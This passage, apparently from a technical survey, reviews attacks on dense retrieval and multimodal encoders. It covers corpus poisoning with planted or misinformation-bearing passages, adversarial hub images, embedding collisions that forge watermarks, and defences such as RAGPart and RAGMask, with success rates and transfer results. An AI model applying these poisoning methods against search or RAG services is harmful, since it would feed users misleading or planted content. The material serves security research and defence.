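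Overlap between the training and test queries explains only part of this. When the researchers gave each test query only the passage aimed at its nearest group of training queries, success on scientific papers fell from 76.1% to 28.6%, so passages aimed at other groups had produced most of the success.

Most of the planted text was unreadable, but a planted passage can also carry a message. In one variant, each passage had to begin with a fixed sentence of misinformation. Planting ten such passages still put misinformation in the top 20 results for 59.6% of queries.

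Li and colleagues replaced each batch of queries with its average embedding. This cut the time per passage from four hours to fifteen minutes, and with 50 passages the attack was about as strong as before or stronger, as the first formula predicts. They also tested an attacker who knows no queries and targets the average document embedding instead. Planted passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection, about one passage in ArguAna and six in a collection of financial questions, reached the top 20 for over 80% of queries on both Contrievers. This attack had little effect on DPR or on Dragon+, a newer encoder.

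### The part played by vector length

Much of Contriever's weakness comes from scoring documents by dot product without scaling embeddings to length one, so a longer vector gets a higher score at the same angle to the query. In ArguAna, Li and colleagues measured an average embedding length of 8.51 for planted passages and 1.69 for ordinary ones. A planted passage with a cosine of 0.16 could therefore match an ordinary one with a cosine of 0.8. For Dragon+, which resisted the attack much better, the corresponding lengths were 70.87 and 65.65.

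*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* also reports a test of the attack without this advantage. Before any change, the attack succeeded for 99.4% of queries, and ordinary top-20 accuracy was 56.7%. Capping vector length at 1.75 reduced the attack's success rate to 0.6% and accuracy to 53.4%. Scaling every vector to length one reduced them to 0.0% and 49.8%.

Contriever's sensitivity to length therefore helped search in part, but most of the attack's gain came from sensitivity that did not. The test probably overstates how much the cap protects, because an attacker could build new passages for the capped system. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024) likewise found encoders using the dot product more vulnerable than those using the cosine.

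### Nonsense with a real document's embedding

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li and Lupart, 2025) targets the embedding of a single document instead of an average. The method adjusts the document's token vectors directly, and a second network turns the result back into text. It searches for text that shares few tokens with the original but has nearly the same embedding. The attacker needs no queries, because any query that retrieves the original should also retrieve the new text.

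Li and Lupart tested this on SimLM, a text encoder, with up to 100 queries from each of six datasets. For each query, they made a double of the top-ranked document. On Natural Questions, the double reached the top ten for 49.0% of queries. Token replacement, the older method, reached the top ten for 77.3%, but it took nearly ten minutes per document rather than two, and its text was far less fluent. They describe the two methods as comparable in strength, although token replacement reached the top ten more often on all six datasets.

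Three search specialists then judged 30 of the doubles and found that 90% did not answer the query and 93% did not express the same information as the original. About a tenth of the doubles may therefore have been reasonable results.

The other doubles have the same effect as invariance-based adversarial examples, although the change to the text is large. The text no longer means what the original did, but its embedding is almost the same. This attack succeeds because the encoder is insensitive to a difference that matters to readers, so making the encoder less sensitive would not prevent it.

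### A picture that comes first for most captions

In high-dimensional spaces, some points, called hubs, happen to be among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Hubs are a long-standing problem in search because they turn up for queries they do not answer. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker can turn almost any picture or sound recording into a much stronger hub.

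Their main test used MS COCO, a collection of 5,000 pictures with 25,000 captions that served as queries. They averaged the embeddings of 100 randomly chosen captions, then changed the pixels of a random picture to move its embedding towards that average. No pixel could change by more than 16/255, about 6% of its range, so that people would still see the original content. This limit is twice the one in the ARIA experiments.

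With the encoder ImageBind, one such picture came first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, while the strongest natural hub in the collection came first for 102. Zhang and colleagues made 100 such pictures for each of four encoders, and the table gives the averages. The last column shows how often a picture came first when they built it using only the other three encoders.

| Encoder | Right picture first, before | Right picture first, after | Planted picture first | Planted picture first, encoder unseen |
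|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 48.4% | 10.9% | 85.1% | 76.9% |
| OpenCLIP-ViT | 48.5% | 11.3% | 84.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenCLIP-RN50 | 28.3% | 1.4% | 97.6% | 0.1% |
| AudioCLIP | 18.8% | 8.8% | 62.0% | 0.2% |

The attack mostly affected the top result. With ImageBind, the right picture was among the first ten results for 79.8% of captions, down from 81.0%, because one planted item can push the others down by only one place. The attack therefore matters most to people who look only at the first result.

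With ImageBind, the planted picture still came first for 62.8% of captions under a tighter pixel limit of 8/255, and for 91.5% under a looser limit of 64/255, so most of the effect needs only a small change to the picture. Using more than 100 captions hardly helped. Zhang and colleagues also aimed at the medoid, the real caption closest to the others, instead of the average. The planted picture then came first for only 11.8% of captions. The attack therefore depends on aiming at a point between the captions, where there may be no real caption.

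An attacker can also aim a hub at one subject. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning, a picture aimed at one cluster came first for every caption in that cluster and for 8.6% of captions overall. A picture aimed at captions containing a particular word came first for 28.6% of them and almost never for other captions. An advertiser might prefer a targeted hub because it is less conspicuous.

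Searches were more robust when the query was a picture instead of a caption. In a collection of 200 bird photographs, the planted picture came first for only 5.5% of queries with ImageBind, though it was among the first ten for 87.7%. Ten results are a twentieth of this collection, so the 87.7% is weak evidence about larger ones.

### Encoders the attacker has not seen

The attack's success against unseen encoders was largely limited to those with close relatives in the set. ImageBind, for example, uses OpenCLIP-ViT's image encoder, so an attacker who has one nearly has the other. Against the two encoders without a close relative, the planted picture ranked first for 0.1% and 0.2% of captions, compared with 0.02% expected by chance.

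Zhang and colleagues also attacked an example image search published by Pinecone, a company that sells a database for embeddings. The search runs on a version of CLIP that they did not have, so they built the attack with a public one. On the bird photographs, the planted picture came first for 7.5% of queries and was among the first five for 31.7%. The attack can therefore work without the exact encoder, but the target was a demonstration with a small collection, not a service with customers.

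An attacker who has no similar encoder can send inputs to the system and learn from the embeddings it returns. After 100,000 requests, the planted picture came first for between 0.7% and 5.0% of captions. The success rate also depended on which queries the attacker averaged. Hubs built from video captions came first for 35.8% of the MS COCO captions, compared with 4.8% for hubs built from descriptions of birds.

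*Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* reports that text attacks transferred between the two versions of Contriever with a success rate below 0.5%, and did not transfer between different families of encoder. Li and colleagues tested transfer among seven encoders, and most of the success rates were 0.0%. The doubles that Li and Lupart made transferred better than token replacement on most datasets, perhaps because the doubles are closer to ordinary text.

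### Remedies for natural hubs

Most current remedies for natural hubs adjust scores after encoding. Zhang and colleagues tested Querybank Normalization, which stores a set of typical queries and records which items rank first for them. When one of those items ranks first for a new query, the system scales its score down according to how well it matches the typical queries overall, so an item that is similar to everything loses its advantage.

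| Type of planted picture | First for its target captions, no remedy | First for its target captions, with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at all captions | 85.1% | 0.0% |
| Aimed at captions with one word | 28.6% | 22.9% |
| Aimed at one cluster of captions | 100.0% | 95.3% |

The remedy stopped the general hub and slightly improved ordinary search, from 48.4% to 49.9%. Although the attacker had not tried to evade it, it failed against hubs aimed at one subject, because the set of typical queries contains few on that subject and the hub does not stand out on the rest.

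The remedy also takes a lot of computation, since the system has to repeat the calculation whenever somebody adds an item. Until then, a new hub has no record and keeps its full score. With a faster variant, the general hub appeared in the first ten results for 45.2% of captions, compared with 12.2% for the full version. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) instead describes a scanner that searches a collection for planted hubs.

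### What the altered picture exploits

The image attack combines two weaknesses. A small change to the picture moves its embedding a long way, and the new embedding is closer to those of many captions than the embeddings of the correct pictures are.

The published averages for ImageBind give a lower bound on how far the attack moves a picture's embedding. The average cosine with the captions is 0.014 for a random picture, 0.392 for the altered one and 0.454 for the centre of the captions. The last figure is also the length of *c*, so dividing the other two by it gives their cosines with the centre's direction. These are 0.03 and 0.86, or angles of about 88 and 30 degrees. A typical picture's embedding therefore has to turn by at least 58 degrees, while no pixel changes by more than 6% of its range.

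Search does not seem to need that much sensitivity. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in Restricted ImageNet lie far enough apart for some classifier to resist changes of this size, although the distinctions between captions are finer than those between these classes. Adversarial training against smaller changes reduced the ARIA encoder's clean performance only a little but reduced that of LORE's encoder considerably. Part of the sensitivity is clearly unnecessary, but current training methods do not remove it from CLIP-like encoders without reducing clean performance.

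Zhang and colleagues write that retrieval models must react to small changes in their input to tell clean inputs apart, and that attackers can use the same sensitivity to make hubs. Citing earlier work, they give this as a reason why robust training is difficult for retrieval, but they do not test whether a robustly trained encoder would make search worse.

The second weakness would remain even if the first were fixed. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the search can use any image that the encoder places near the centre, whatever it shows, so no pixel limit applies. The attack fails only if the correct pictures lie closer to their captions than this image does. In ImageBind, a picture's average cosine with its own caption is 0.311, compared with 0.454 for the centre.

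The formula for the length of *c* shows where the 0.454 comes from. The average cosine between two captions is 0.219, and √0.219 is about 0.47. Captions crowd into one region of the sphere, while their pictures lie in another. Having an unrelated picture among the captions does not improve search, and bringing matching pairs closer together would improve both clean search and resistance to hubs. Spreading captions more evenly would also shorten *c*. This fits the evidence: *GASLITEing the Retrieval* reports that encoders with evenly spread embeddings resist poisoning better, though this is a correlation and its cause is unknown.

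A document can legitimately be close to many queries about a single subject. A good overview of safe foods for dogs should lie near every query about what dogs can eat, so a useful encoder must allow some document to sit near the centre of those queries. The problem with a document planted there is its content, which its position alone does not reveal.

### What the planted text exploits

Planted passages built to fool one encoder almost never fool another. Contriever, DPR and ANCE all find relevant passages, so they must share some reactions to words and subjects. If the attack relied mainly on those shared reactions, it should often transfer between encoders. Most of its strength therefore seems to come from peculiarities of the encoder it targets, such as Contriever's long vectors. This evidence is indirect, because two encoders might require the same sensitivity but implement it differently.

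A small training experiment supports this reading. Li and Lupart fine-tuned SimLM with 7,000 of their doubles as non-matching documents. Attack success fell only slightly, by an average of 7.9% of its previous value, and clean nDCG@10 rose by 0.002.

*SentAttack* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested keyword stuffing on web documents that a dense retriever ranked outside its first 100 results. Replacing some of the documents' words with words from the query moved 37.8% of those ranked between 101 and 200 into the top ten, and 15.1% of those ranked below 1,000. The paper's own method, which adds text from relevant documents and then optimizes the wording, raised these figures to 55.4% and 34.9%.

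An encoder has to react to the query's words or their synonyms in a document, because relevant documents usually contain them. Stuffing exploits this reaction, and it works because the encoder reacts too little to whether the words form an answer. An encoder that handled the arrangement of words better could resist stuffing without ignoring the words, although the near-miss experiments suggest that this is hard to train.

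Planted passages aimed at groups of queries had no success against BM25, because a short passage can contain only a few of the words in many different queries. This limit doesn't protect BM25 against a page stuffed with the words of one popular query.

### Manipulation outside the laboratory

None of these experiments attacked a search service with real users. Li and colleagues write that corpus poisoning is fairly common in practice and mention malicious product descriptions in online catalogues, but they name no incident. Zhang and colleagues mention that music platforms struggle with people who promote their own content by illicit means. Wei and colleagues cite earlier research showing that malicious edits to Wikipedia are feasible. None of the three papers documents a case from 2025 or 2026 in which someone manipulated a deployed AI search system through its embeddings, and it remains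 an open question whether this has happened.

A successful manipulation of an AI search service would not be enough to prove that someone attacked the encoder. For a page to mislead the service, the retriever has to find it and the language model that writes the answer has to rely on it. A persuasive but false page that ranks well for ordinary reasons attacks only the language model. Even in attacks on retrieval, keyword stuffing can raise a page's rank in a dense retriever without any knowledge of the encoder.

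The transfer results suggest a way to tell whether a suspect page ranks high because of its words and subject or because of an attack on the embedding. An investigator could rank the page with BM25 and with several unrelated encoders. If it ranks high with all of them, its words and subject are probably the reason. If it ranks high only with the service's own encoder, and is not about what users asked, an attack is the likelier explanation.

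## Comparisons across many retrieval models

If attackers exploit the sensitivity that good search requires, better retrievers should be easier to attack. Researchers can test this by attacking many encoders with the same method and comparing how often the attacks succeed with how well each encoder searches when it isn't attacked. Published encoders also differ in other ways, so a correlation between search quality and vulnerability could have several causes, and a real effect could exist even if no correlation appears.

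### Eight encoders under the same attack

In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li and colleagues compared two older BERT-type encoders with six built on language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They measured search quality without an attack on 30 datasets, but corpus poisoning on only three. With full access to the encoder, they built 50-token passages by replacing tokens, then planted 10 or 50 in each collection. The attack columns below show how often at least one of 50 planted passages reached the top 20 for new queries.

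| Encoder | Natural Questions, nDCG@10 | Attack | MS MARCO, nDCG@10 | Attack | HotpotQA, nDCG@10 | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 0.498 | 94.8% | 0.407 | 89.3% | 0.638 | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.606 | 21.2% | 0.384 | 6.1% | 0.695 | 55.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.649 | 5.2% | 0.437 | 0.3% | 0.768 | 11.0% |
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | 0.704 | 14.8% | 0.449 | 0.7% | 0.764 | 43.8% |
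| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | 0.668 | 0.0% | 0.460 | 0.0% | 0.730 | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 0.526 | 3.8% | 0.322 | 0.1% | 0.628 | 0.7% |
| DIVER | 0.542 | 20.7% | 0.314 | 8.4% | 0.658 | 13.5% |
| ReasonEmbed | 0.607 | 11.9% | 0.323 | 10.1% | 0.444 | 24.1% |

gte-Qwen2, the best retriever on MS MARCO, was also the only encoder on which no planted passage succeeded. Excluding Contriever, which does not scale its vectors to length one, the correlation between clean performance and attack success across the other seven encoders is −0.19 on Natural Questions, −0.67 on MS MARCO and 0.07 on HotpotQA. With seven encoders, only a correlation beyond about 0.75 in either direction would be unlikely to arise by chance. The data therefore show no sign that better retrievers are easier to poison, but do not show that they are safer either.

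Encoders are hard to rank by quality because the order changes with the dataset. ReasonEmbed, which was trained for queries that need reasoning, scored highest on nine of the 12 datasets in a reasoning benchmark but fell below BM25 on HotpotQA. To separate an encoder's ability from the difficulty of the material, Li and colleagues modeled each query's score as the sum of the effects of the encoder, the type of task, the combination of the two, the difficulty of the dataset and the difficulty of the query. After this adjustment, Qwen3, gte-Qwen2 and Linq averaged 0.48 to 0.49, while the other dense encoders averaged 0.37 to 0.43. The top three include the most resistant encoder, but also Linq, and only Contriever and BGE-M3 were more vulnerable than Linq on HotpotQA.

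Li and colleagues also planted each encoder's passages in the collections of the other seven. Every success rate was below 1%, so the weak transfer seen among older encoders extends to those built on language models.

### Nine smaller encoders under a stronger attack

A low attack success rate may mean that an encoder is robust or that the attack is weak. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* introduced a stronger form of token replacement and used it on nine encoders, most with about 110 million parameters. The method replaces several tokens in each round and averages the gradient over random variations of the text. It also discards any token sequence that would change when converted to text and tokenized again, because an attacker can publish only text.

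Each planted passage began with a fixed negative statement, followed by 100 optimized tokens. When the attacker knew the query in advance, the passage ranked first for all 50 test queries on every encoder. The encoders differed only when one set of passages had to work for queries the attacker had not seen. The subject attack used ten passages aimed at queries about one subject, such as Harry Potter or mortgages, and the general attack used 100 passages aimed at all queries. The table scores both attacks by places in the top ten among 8.8 million MS MARCO passages. The fourth column gives the cosine between a query and an unrelated statement before any optimization.

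| Encoder | Similarity score | Clean nDCG@10 | Unrelated statement | Subject attack | General attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 0.206 | | 100.0% | 93.6% |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | Dot product | 0.407 | | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 0.388 | | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| multi-qa-mpnet | Dot product | 0.407 | | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 0.418 | 0.17 | 79.0% | 18.6% |
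| E5 | Cosine | 0.418 | 0.69 | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 0.412 | 0.40 | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | Cosine | 0.365 | 0.02 | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | Cosine | 0.397 | 0.00 | 26.5% | 0.5% |

Across all nine encoders, clean performance and the success of the subject attack have a correlation of −0.40. The correlation is negative because of the first Contriever, which retrieves worst and is the easiest to attack. Among the other eight encoders it is 0.49, and among the five encoders that use cosine similarity it is 0.65. These positive correlations fit the prediction that better retrievers are easier to attack, but they are weak evidence. Correlations of this size often arise by chance among so few encoders, and the clean scores of the eight differ by only about 0.05.

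The two Contrievers differ mainly in their training, so they allow a closer comparison. After training on MS MARCO, Contriever's clean score on that dataset doubled and the general attack succeeded far less often. In this pair, the model that was better at distinguishing relevant passages was also more resistant to the attack.

The researchers conclude that encoders using the dot product are more vulnerable. The subject attack's average success rate is 79% on dot-product encoders and 52% on cosine encoders, but the dot-product average drops to 58% without the two Contrievers. The two encoders built on MPNet are better evidence, because their clean scores are similar and the subject attack succeeded about twice as often on the one that uses the dot product. However, they also differ in pooling and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the scoring method.

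A stronger attack can change which encoders appear most robust. With one planted passage per subject, an older token-replacement method reached the top ten for only 0.2% of queries on GTR-T5, so it looked like the most resistant of the nine encoders. The stronger method succeeded for 17.0%, more than on MiniLM (12.4%) or all-mpnet-base-v2 (5.0%). Similarly, Li and colleagues' attack had a 0% success rate on gte-Qwen2, but a better attack might succeed. The stronger method also worked on smaller language-model encoders. It was about as effective on Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B as on the average small encoder, and slightly less effective on Stella, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

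### Image encoders and forged watermarks

*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, 2025) tested the same prediction on images. The goal was a hidden mark that anyone can check but only the publisher can create. The publisher computes an image's embedding, signs it with a secret key and hides both the embedding and the signature in the image. To check the image, a viewer extracts the hidden data, verifies the signature with a public key and compares the signed embedding with a newly computed one.

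The design is safe only if nobody can give an unrelated picture the same embedding. Otherwise an attacker could copy a publisher's hidden data into a different picture, which would then pass the check. The embedding must still tolerate resizing and other ordinary changes, so the encoder needs the same selective sensitivity as a good search system.

Fairoze and colleagues found that attackers can force such collisions in current leading image encoders, though better encoders tended to resist more. They describe the correlation as weak but significant, and suggest that future models that capture human vision better may be robust without special training. A conflict between quality and robustness would produce the opposite correlation. The result does not show that improving an encoder's performance makes it more resistant, and greater resistance is not enough for a watermark, which needs collisions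 to be almost impossible.

### Typing errors and synonyms

Search queries also change without any attacker. Li and colleagues altered queries from four datasets in five ways and measured the percentage drop in nDCG@10. On MS MARCO, misspelling one word lowered Contriever's score by about 42% and BGE-M3's by about 17%, compared with 6–12% for Qwen3, Linq and gte-Qwen2. These three models, the best at search, were the least affected by a change that should not matter. DIVER and ReasonEmbed are also built on language models but lost about 27%, so being built on a language model is not enough to protect against misspellings.

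Replacing one word with a synonym lowered every encoder's retrieval performance by 22–27% on MS MARCO. Paraphrasing lowered it by 13–20% there but only about 3% on HotpotQA. Li and colleagues suggest that query length explains part of the difference. MS MARCO queries average six words and HotpotQA queries almost 18, so one changed word is a larger part of an MS MARCO query.

Some of the altered queries no longer mean quite the same thing. In one published example, the synonym program turned "when did the apple iphone se come out" into a query ending in "arriving out". In another, swapping two words produced "who back the doc in plays to the future". Part of the drop after such a change comes from the damaged query, so these percentages overstate the effect of harmless rewording.

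Removing function words from a query usually leaves its subject clear, as in "donkey talk bible" for a question about where the donkey talks in the Bible. Removing them lowered BGE-M3's score on Natural Questions by about 20.5%. Other encoders' scores fell less, which suggests that much of BGE-M3's sensitivity to these words is unnecessary for search.

### Embedding spread, smoothness and size

Li and colleagues then looked for properties that predict robustness across encoders. They measured how crowded each embedding space is by averaging the cosine between 100,000 random pairs of documents. A high average means the embeddings share a common direction. Li and colleagues also used IsoScore, which measures how evenly the embeddings vary across dimensions.

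Their third measure was the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. They averaged it over each encoder's layers as a rough substitute for the Lipschitz constant. The table shows correlations across seven encoders, excluding Contriever. An asterisk marks correlations that Li and colleagues found statistically significant.

| Property of the encoder | Measure of weakness | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
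|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | Drop after misspelling | 0.92\* | 0.91\* | 0.75 |
| Average cosine | Drop after synonyms | 0.85\* | 0.97\* | 0.71 |
| Average cosine | Poisoning success | Not significant | 0.91\* | Not significant |
| IsoScore | Poisoning success | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Spectral norm | Drop after misspelling | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Spectral norm | Poisoning success | 0.01 | 0.39 | −0.04 |

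Encoders with crowded embeddings were consistently more fragile when the wording of a query changed. The link between crowding and poisoning is much less certain. It was significant on only one dataset, where four of the seven encoders had poisoning success rates below 1% and the other three had 6–10%, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between two small groups. The trend was the opposite for IsoScore, with slightly more poisoning in encoders that used their dimensions more evenly, but it was not significant.

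The spectral norm results are consistent with the theory of safe radii. Multiplying the layers' norms gives a bound on the Lipschitz constant, but Li and colleagues averaged them. The safe radius also depends on the margin, which the spectral norm does not measure.

Comparing sizes within one model family removes some of the differences between encoders. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3-Embedding with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, misspellings reduced retrieval performance by 17.4% for the smallest model and 10.1% for the largest. On HotpotQA, poisoning succeeded 25.1% of the time against the smallest model and 11.0% against the largest. On Natural Questions, however, poisoning succeeded slightly less often against the middle model than against the largest. Larger models in this family also retrieve better, so quality and robustness increased together. Three models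 are too few to establish that size is the cause, and a larger model may simply need a stronger attack.

To test whether crowded embeddings make an encoder fragile, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 encoder with a penalty on similar document embeddings. On FiQA, a collection of financial questions, the average cosine similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.139, while nDCG@10 stayed at 0.355. The new encoder was not consistently better at handling altered queries. Crowding therefore identifies fragile encoders but does not seem to cause their fragility to altered queries. The researchers report only the effect on altered queries, so whether crowding makes encoders easier to poison remains an open question.

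### How a shared direction could help an attacker

A simple model shows why crowding might matter for poisoning but not for typing errors. Suppose every ordinary embedding has the same component along a direction *u*, shared by all texts, and a remaining part that depends on the content:

$$E(x)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,u+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,v(x)$$

Here *u* and *v*(*x*) have length one, and every *v*(*x*) is perpendicular to *u*. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the shared part. The similarity of a query and a document is then

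$$s(q,d)=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,v(q)\cdot v(d)$$

Raising α compresses the scores but leaves their order unchanged. If a misspelling changes *v*(*q*), it reorders the documents the same way for any α. Fine-tuning that only removes the shared part would therefore change neither clean search nor the effect of misspellings.

Now suppose an attacker finds a text whose embedding is *u* itself. Its similarity to every query is √α. With *t* = *v*(*q*)·*v*(*d*) for the correct document, the planted text ranks higher when

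$$\sqrt{\alpha}>\alpha+(1-\alpha)t,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad t<\frac{\sqrt{\alpha}}{1+\sqrt{\alpha}}$$

At α = 0.64, a correct document with *t* = 0.4 scores 0.784 and the planted text scores 0.8, so the planted text ranks first. At α = 0.04, the correct document scores 0.424 and the planted text scores 0.2, so the attack fails, even though the two encoders rank ordinary documents identically.

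The attack works in this model only if some text can have an embedding with almost no content part. If every text the attacker can write has the ordinary form, a planted text unrelated to the query scores only α and is outranked. A crowded space is therefore a risk when the encoder can also produce embeddings that no normal document has.

### Two meanings of an even spread

*GASLITEing the Retrieval* found that encoders with more evenly spread embeddings usually resisted poisoning better. In its table, the order of the encoders that use cosine similarity mostly follows the score they give an unrelated statement, with Arctic as an exception. Arctic may differ because that score compares a query with a passage, while the attack depends mainly on how close queries are to one another. The finding about even spread seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' experiments, in which evenly spread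 embeddings went with fragile image classification.

An attack on an image classifier moves one picture over the boundary into another category, so it gets easier as the gap between categories shrinks. Poisoning a retrieval system involves placing one document near many queries, which is easier when the queries are closer together.

The earlier example of four embeddings on a circle, two of dogs and two of cats, shows both effects. With even spacing, each embedding lies 45 degrees from the nearest boundary between dogs and cats. With two opposite clusters, the distance is 90 degrees. The clustered arrangement is therefore safer against an attacker trying to make the model mistake a dog for a cat.

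The same four points could also be queries, with an attacker who wants one document to rank first for both dog queries. With even spacing, the best position for that document is midway between the two queries, where it has a cosine of 0.71 with each. In the clustered arrangement, it can have a cosine of 1 with each. If the correct documents have a cosine of 0.8 with their queries, the attack fails with even spacing and succeeds with clustering.

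The two groups of researchers also used different measures. Gupta and colleagues compared distances between classes with distances within them, which distinguishes these two arrangements. The average cosine between pairs, the measure used in the poisoning work, is −1/3 in both, so an encoder can be evenly spread by that measure while its classes form tight clusters.

The poisoning results fit this explanation. The attack on a single known query succeeded on every encoder, whatever its spread, because the planted passage had to reach only one position. Success was lower when ten passages had to cover a subject, and lower still when 100 had to cover all queries. The researchers also simulated an attacker who could place an embedding exactly at the centre of a group of queries without finding a text for it. On every encoder, the real subject attack achieved most of what the simulated one did.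 The differences between encoders therefore seem to come largely from where queries and documents lie, and less from how strongly the encoder reacts to each edit. These studies compared existing encoders, though, and none changed the spread and then repeated the poisoning attack.

### Training encoders of many sizes

In their paper on scaling, Liu and colleagues trained a large set of encoders under matching conditions to isolate the effects of model size and training data. The English encoders were BERT models with 0.5 to 82 million parameters, trained on 30,000 to 480,000 labelled pairs. They repeated the tests on unfamiliar data with Chinese models. They measured performance by contrastive loss on test data, where lower is better.

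The loss followed a power law, a curve that falls quickly at first and then flattens. With |*f*| for the number of parameters, it is

$$\text{loss}(f)=\left(\frac{M}{|f|}\right)^{\mu}+\delta$$

where *M*, μ and δ are constants fitted to the results. The constant δ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes. An equation of the same form describes the effect of more training data. Clean performance improved more with larger models, while performance on unfamiliar kinds of data improved more with additional training examples.

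Resistance to attack varied less regularly with model size. Liu and colleagues replaced important words in documents with synonyms to raise the documents' rank. Larger ordinary encoders generally resisted this better, but the results fluctuated too much to fit a power law. The law fitted only after adversarial training, with constants *M* = 694,000, μ = 1.14 and δ = 0.22. It predicts a loss under attack of about 0.33 for a model with 5 million parameters and 0.224 for one with 82 million. The second figure is so close to the law's lower limit of 0.22 that increasing size alone would reduce the loss very little further.

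The constants are less certain than the smooth curves make them look. The curve for training data predicts a loss of about 0.09 for the 82-million-parameter model with 480,000 examples, but the curve for model size predicts 0.22 for almost the same model and data.

Liu and colleagues then kept model size and data fixed and compared four training methods. Their robustness score averages performance on unfamiliar data and performance under attack, so it does not isolate the loss in performance that comes from resisting attacks.

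- Standard training, with random non-matching passages, gave the worst robustness and limited clean performance.
- Hard negatives improved both.
- Training on noisy documents was more robust than hard negatives but reduced clean performance.
- Adversarial training was the most robust and had poor clean performance.

The researchers varied the weight of each method to draw a Pareto frontier, a curve on which neither clean performance nor robustness can improve without a loss in the other. Most training methods fell below the frontier, so they could be improved on both measures, as in the step from standard training to hard negatives. The frontier is based on only four training methods, and a better method could move it.

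To approach the frontier, Liu and colleagues adjusted the training objective at each step. With ℓ<sub>E</sub> for the loss on ordinary examples and ℓ<sub>R</sub> for the loss on adversarial ones, training minimizes ωℓ<sub>R</sub> + (1 − ω)ℓ<sub>E</sub>. The weight ω changes according to

$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t-0.1\left(\frac{\ell_E}{\ell_R}-\frac{1}{\omega_0}\right)$$

and always stays between 0 and 1. The starting value ω<sub>0</sub> comes from the balance of the two measures on the frontier. If ω<sub>0</sub> is 0.5, the target ratio of the losses is 2. When the actual ratio is 3, ω falls by 0.1, and training puts more weight on ordinary examples. In the experiments, this brought encoders close to the frontier at each size and amount of data.

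The main reported gain, scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as standard training, is an estimate from the fitted equations for a budget of $5,000. The cost formula assumes $0.60 per labelled pair, so $5,000 would buy at most about 8,300 pairs. The smallest training set in the experiments had 30,000 pairs, so the estimate lies outside the tested range.

Liu and colleagues extrapolate much further in the other direction. They estimate that improving both clean performance and robustness by 10% over Llama2Vec, a 7-billion-parameter encoder, would require 175 billion parameters and ten times as much training data. The largest encoder they trained is about 85 times smaller than Llama2Vec and more than 2,000 times smaller than a 175-billion-parameter model.

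## Tests of protection placed outside the encoder

A search system can also leave its encoder unchanged and check documents before or after the search. The encoder then keeps all its sensitivity and avoids the losses that adversarial training often caused, but the checks can reject legitimate documents. Most tests use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from the retrieved passages.

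### Embedding parts and hiding words

RAGPart, one of two defences in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, cuts each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings in groups. Five fragments can form ten different groups of three, so each document gets ten embeddings. The system searches each of the ten sets of embeddings and returns the documents that appear most often in the results.

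The embedding of a fragment from a legitimate document is usually close to that of the whole document. An attacker trying to make an unrelated document rank highly often adds optimized text in only a few places, and averaging weakens its effect. Suppose a planted document has five fragments, one with a similarity of 0.9 to the query and four with 0.1. Of the ten possible groups of three fragments, six contain the first fragment and score about (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.37, while the other four score 0.1. A legitimate document whose fragments all have a similarity of 0.5 ranks above it in all ten searches.

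RAGPart would also push down a long guide to pet care that has a single paragraph about grapes, because the guide has the same pattern of scores as the planted document. This happens even if that paragraph is the best answer in the collection.

When a query arrives, RAGMask retrieves more candidate documents than the system needs. In each one, it hides a few neighbouring tokens at a time and recalculates the document's similarity to the query. If hiding the tokens lowers the similarity by at least a threshold δ, RAGMask deletes them. It then ranks the shortened documents again. In this method, the sign of an attack is a similarity score that depends heavily on a few tokens.

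A legitimate document's relevance often depends on a few tokens too. Hiding "grapes" in "Grapes are toxic to dogs" would probably lower the similarity to the grape query sharply, and RAGMask would then delete the word that makes the document relevant. An encoder that reacted strongly to a single changed dose or negation, as it must to tell near-misses apart, would trigger such deletions more often.

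The table shows results on Natural Questions with four encoders. The attack used a language model to paraphrase unrelated documents until they ranked highly for the query.

| Encoder | Correct document found, no defence | With RAGPart | With RAGMask | Planted document found, no defence | With RAGPart | With RAGMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 78% | 54% | 69% | 91% | 6% | 8% |
| ANCE | 55% | 18% | 35% | 79% | 3% | 8% |
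| Multilingual E5 | 94% | 76% | 80% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| GTE Large | 69% | 49% | 59% | 70% | 5% | 7% |

Both defences stopped most attacks. On ordinary search, RAGPart lost 18 to 37 points and RAGMask lost 9 to 20, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that they preserve it. RAGMask's actual loss is uncertain because the paper lists a mask of one token for the clean results and ten for the attack results.

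Raising RAGMask's threshold, δ, makes the system lose fewer correct documents but retrieve more planted ones. In a test on financial questions, the undefended system retrieved a correct document for 74% of queries and a planted one for 95%. With RAGMask and a ten-token mask, these figures were 66% and 7% at δ = 0.01, and 74% and 49% at δ = 0.1.

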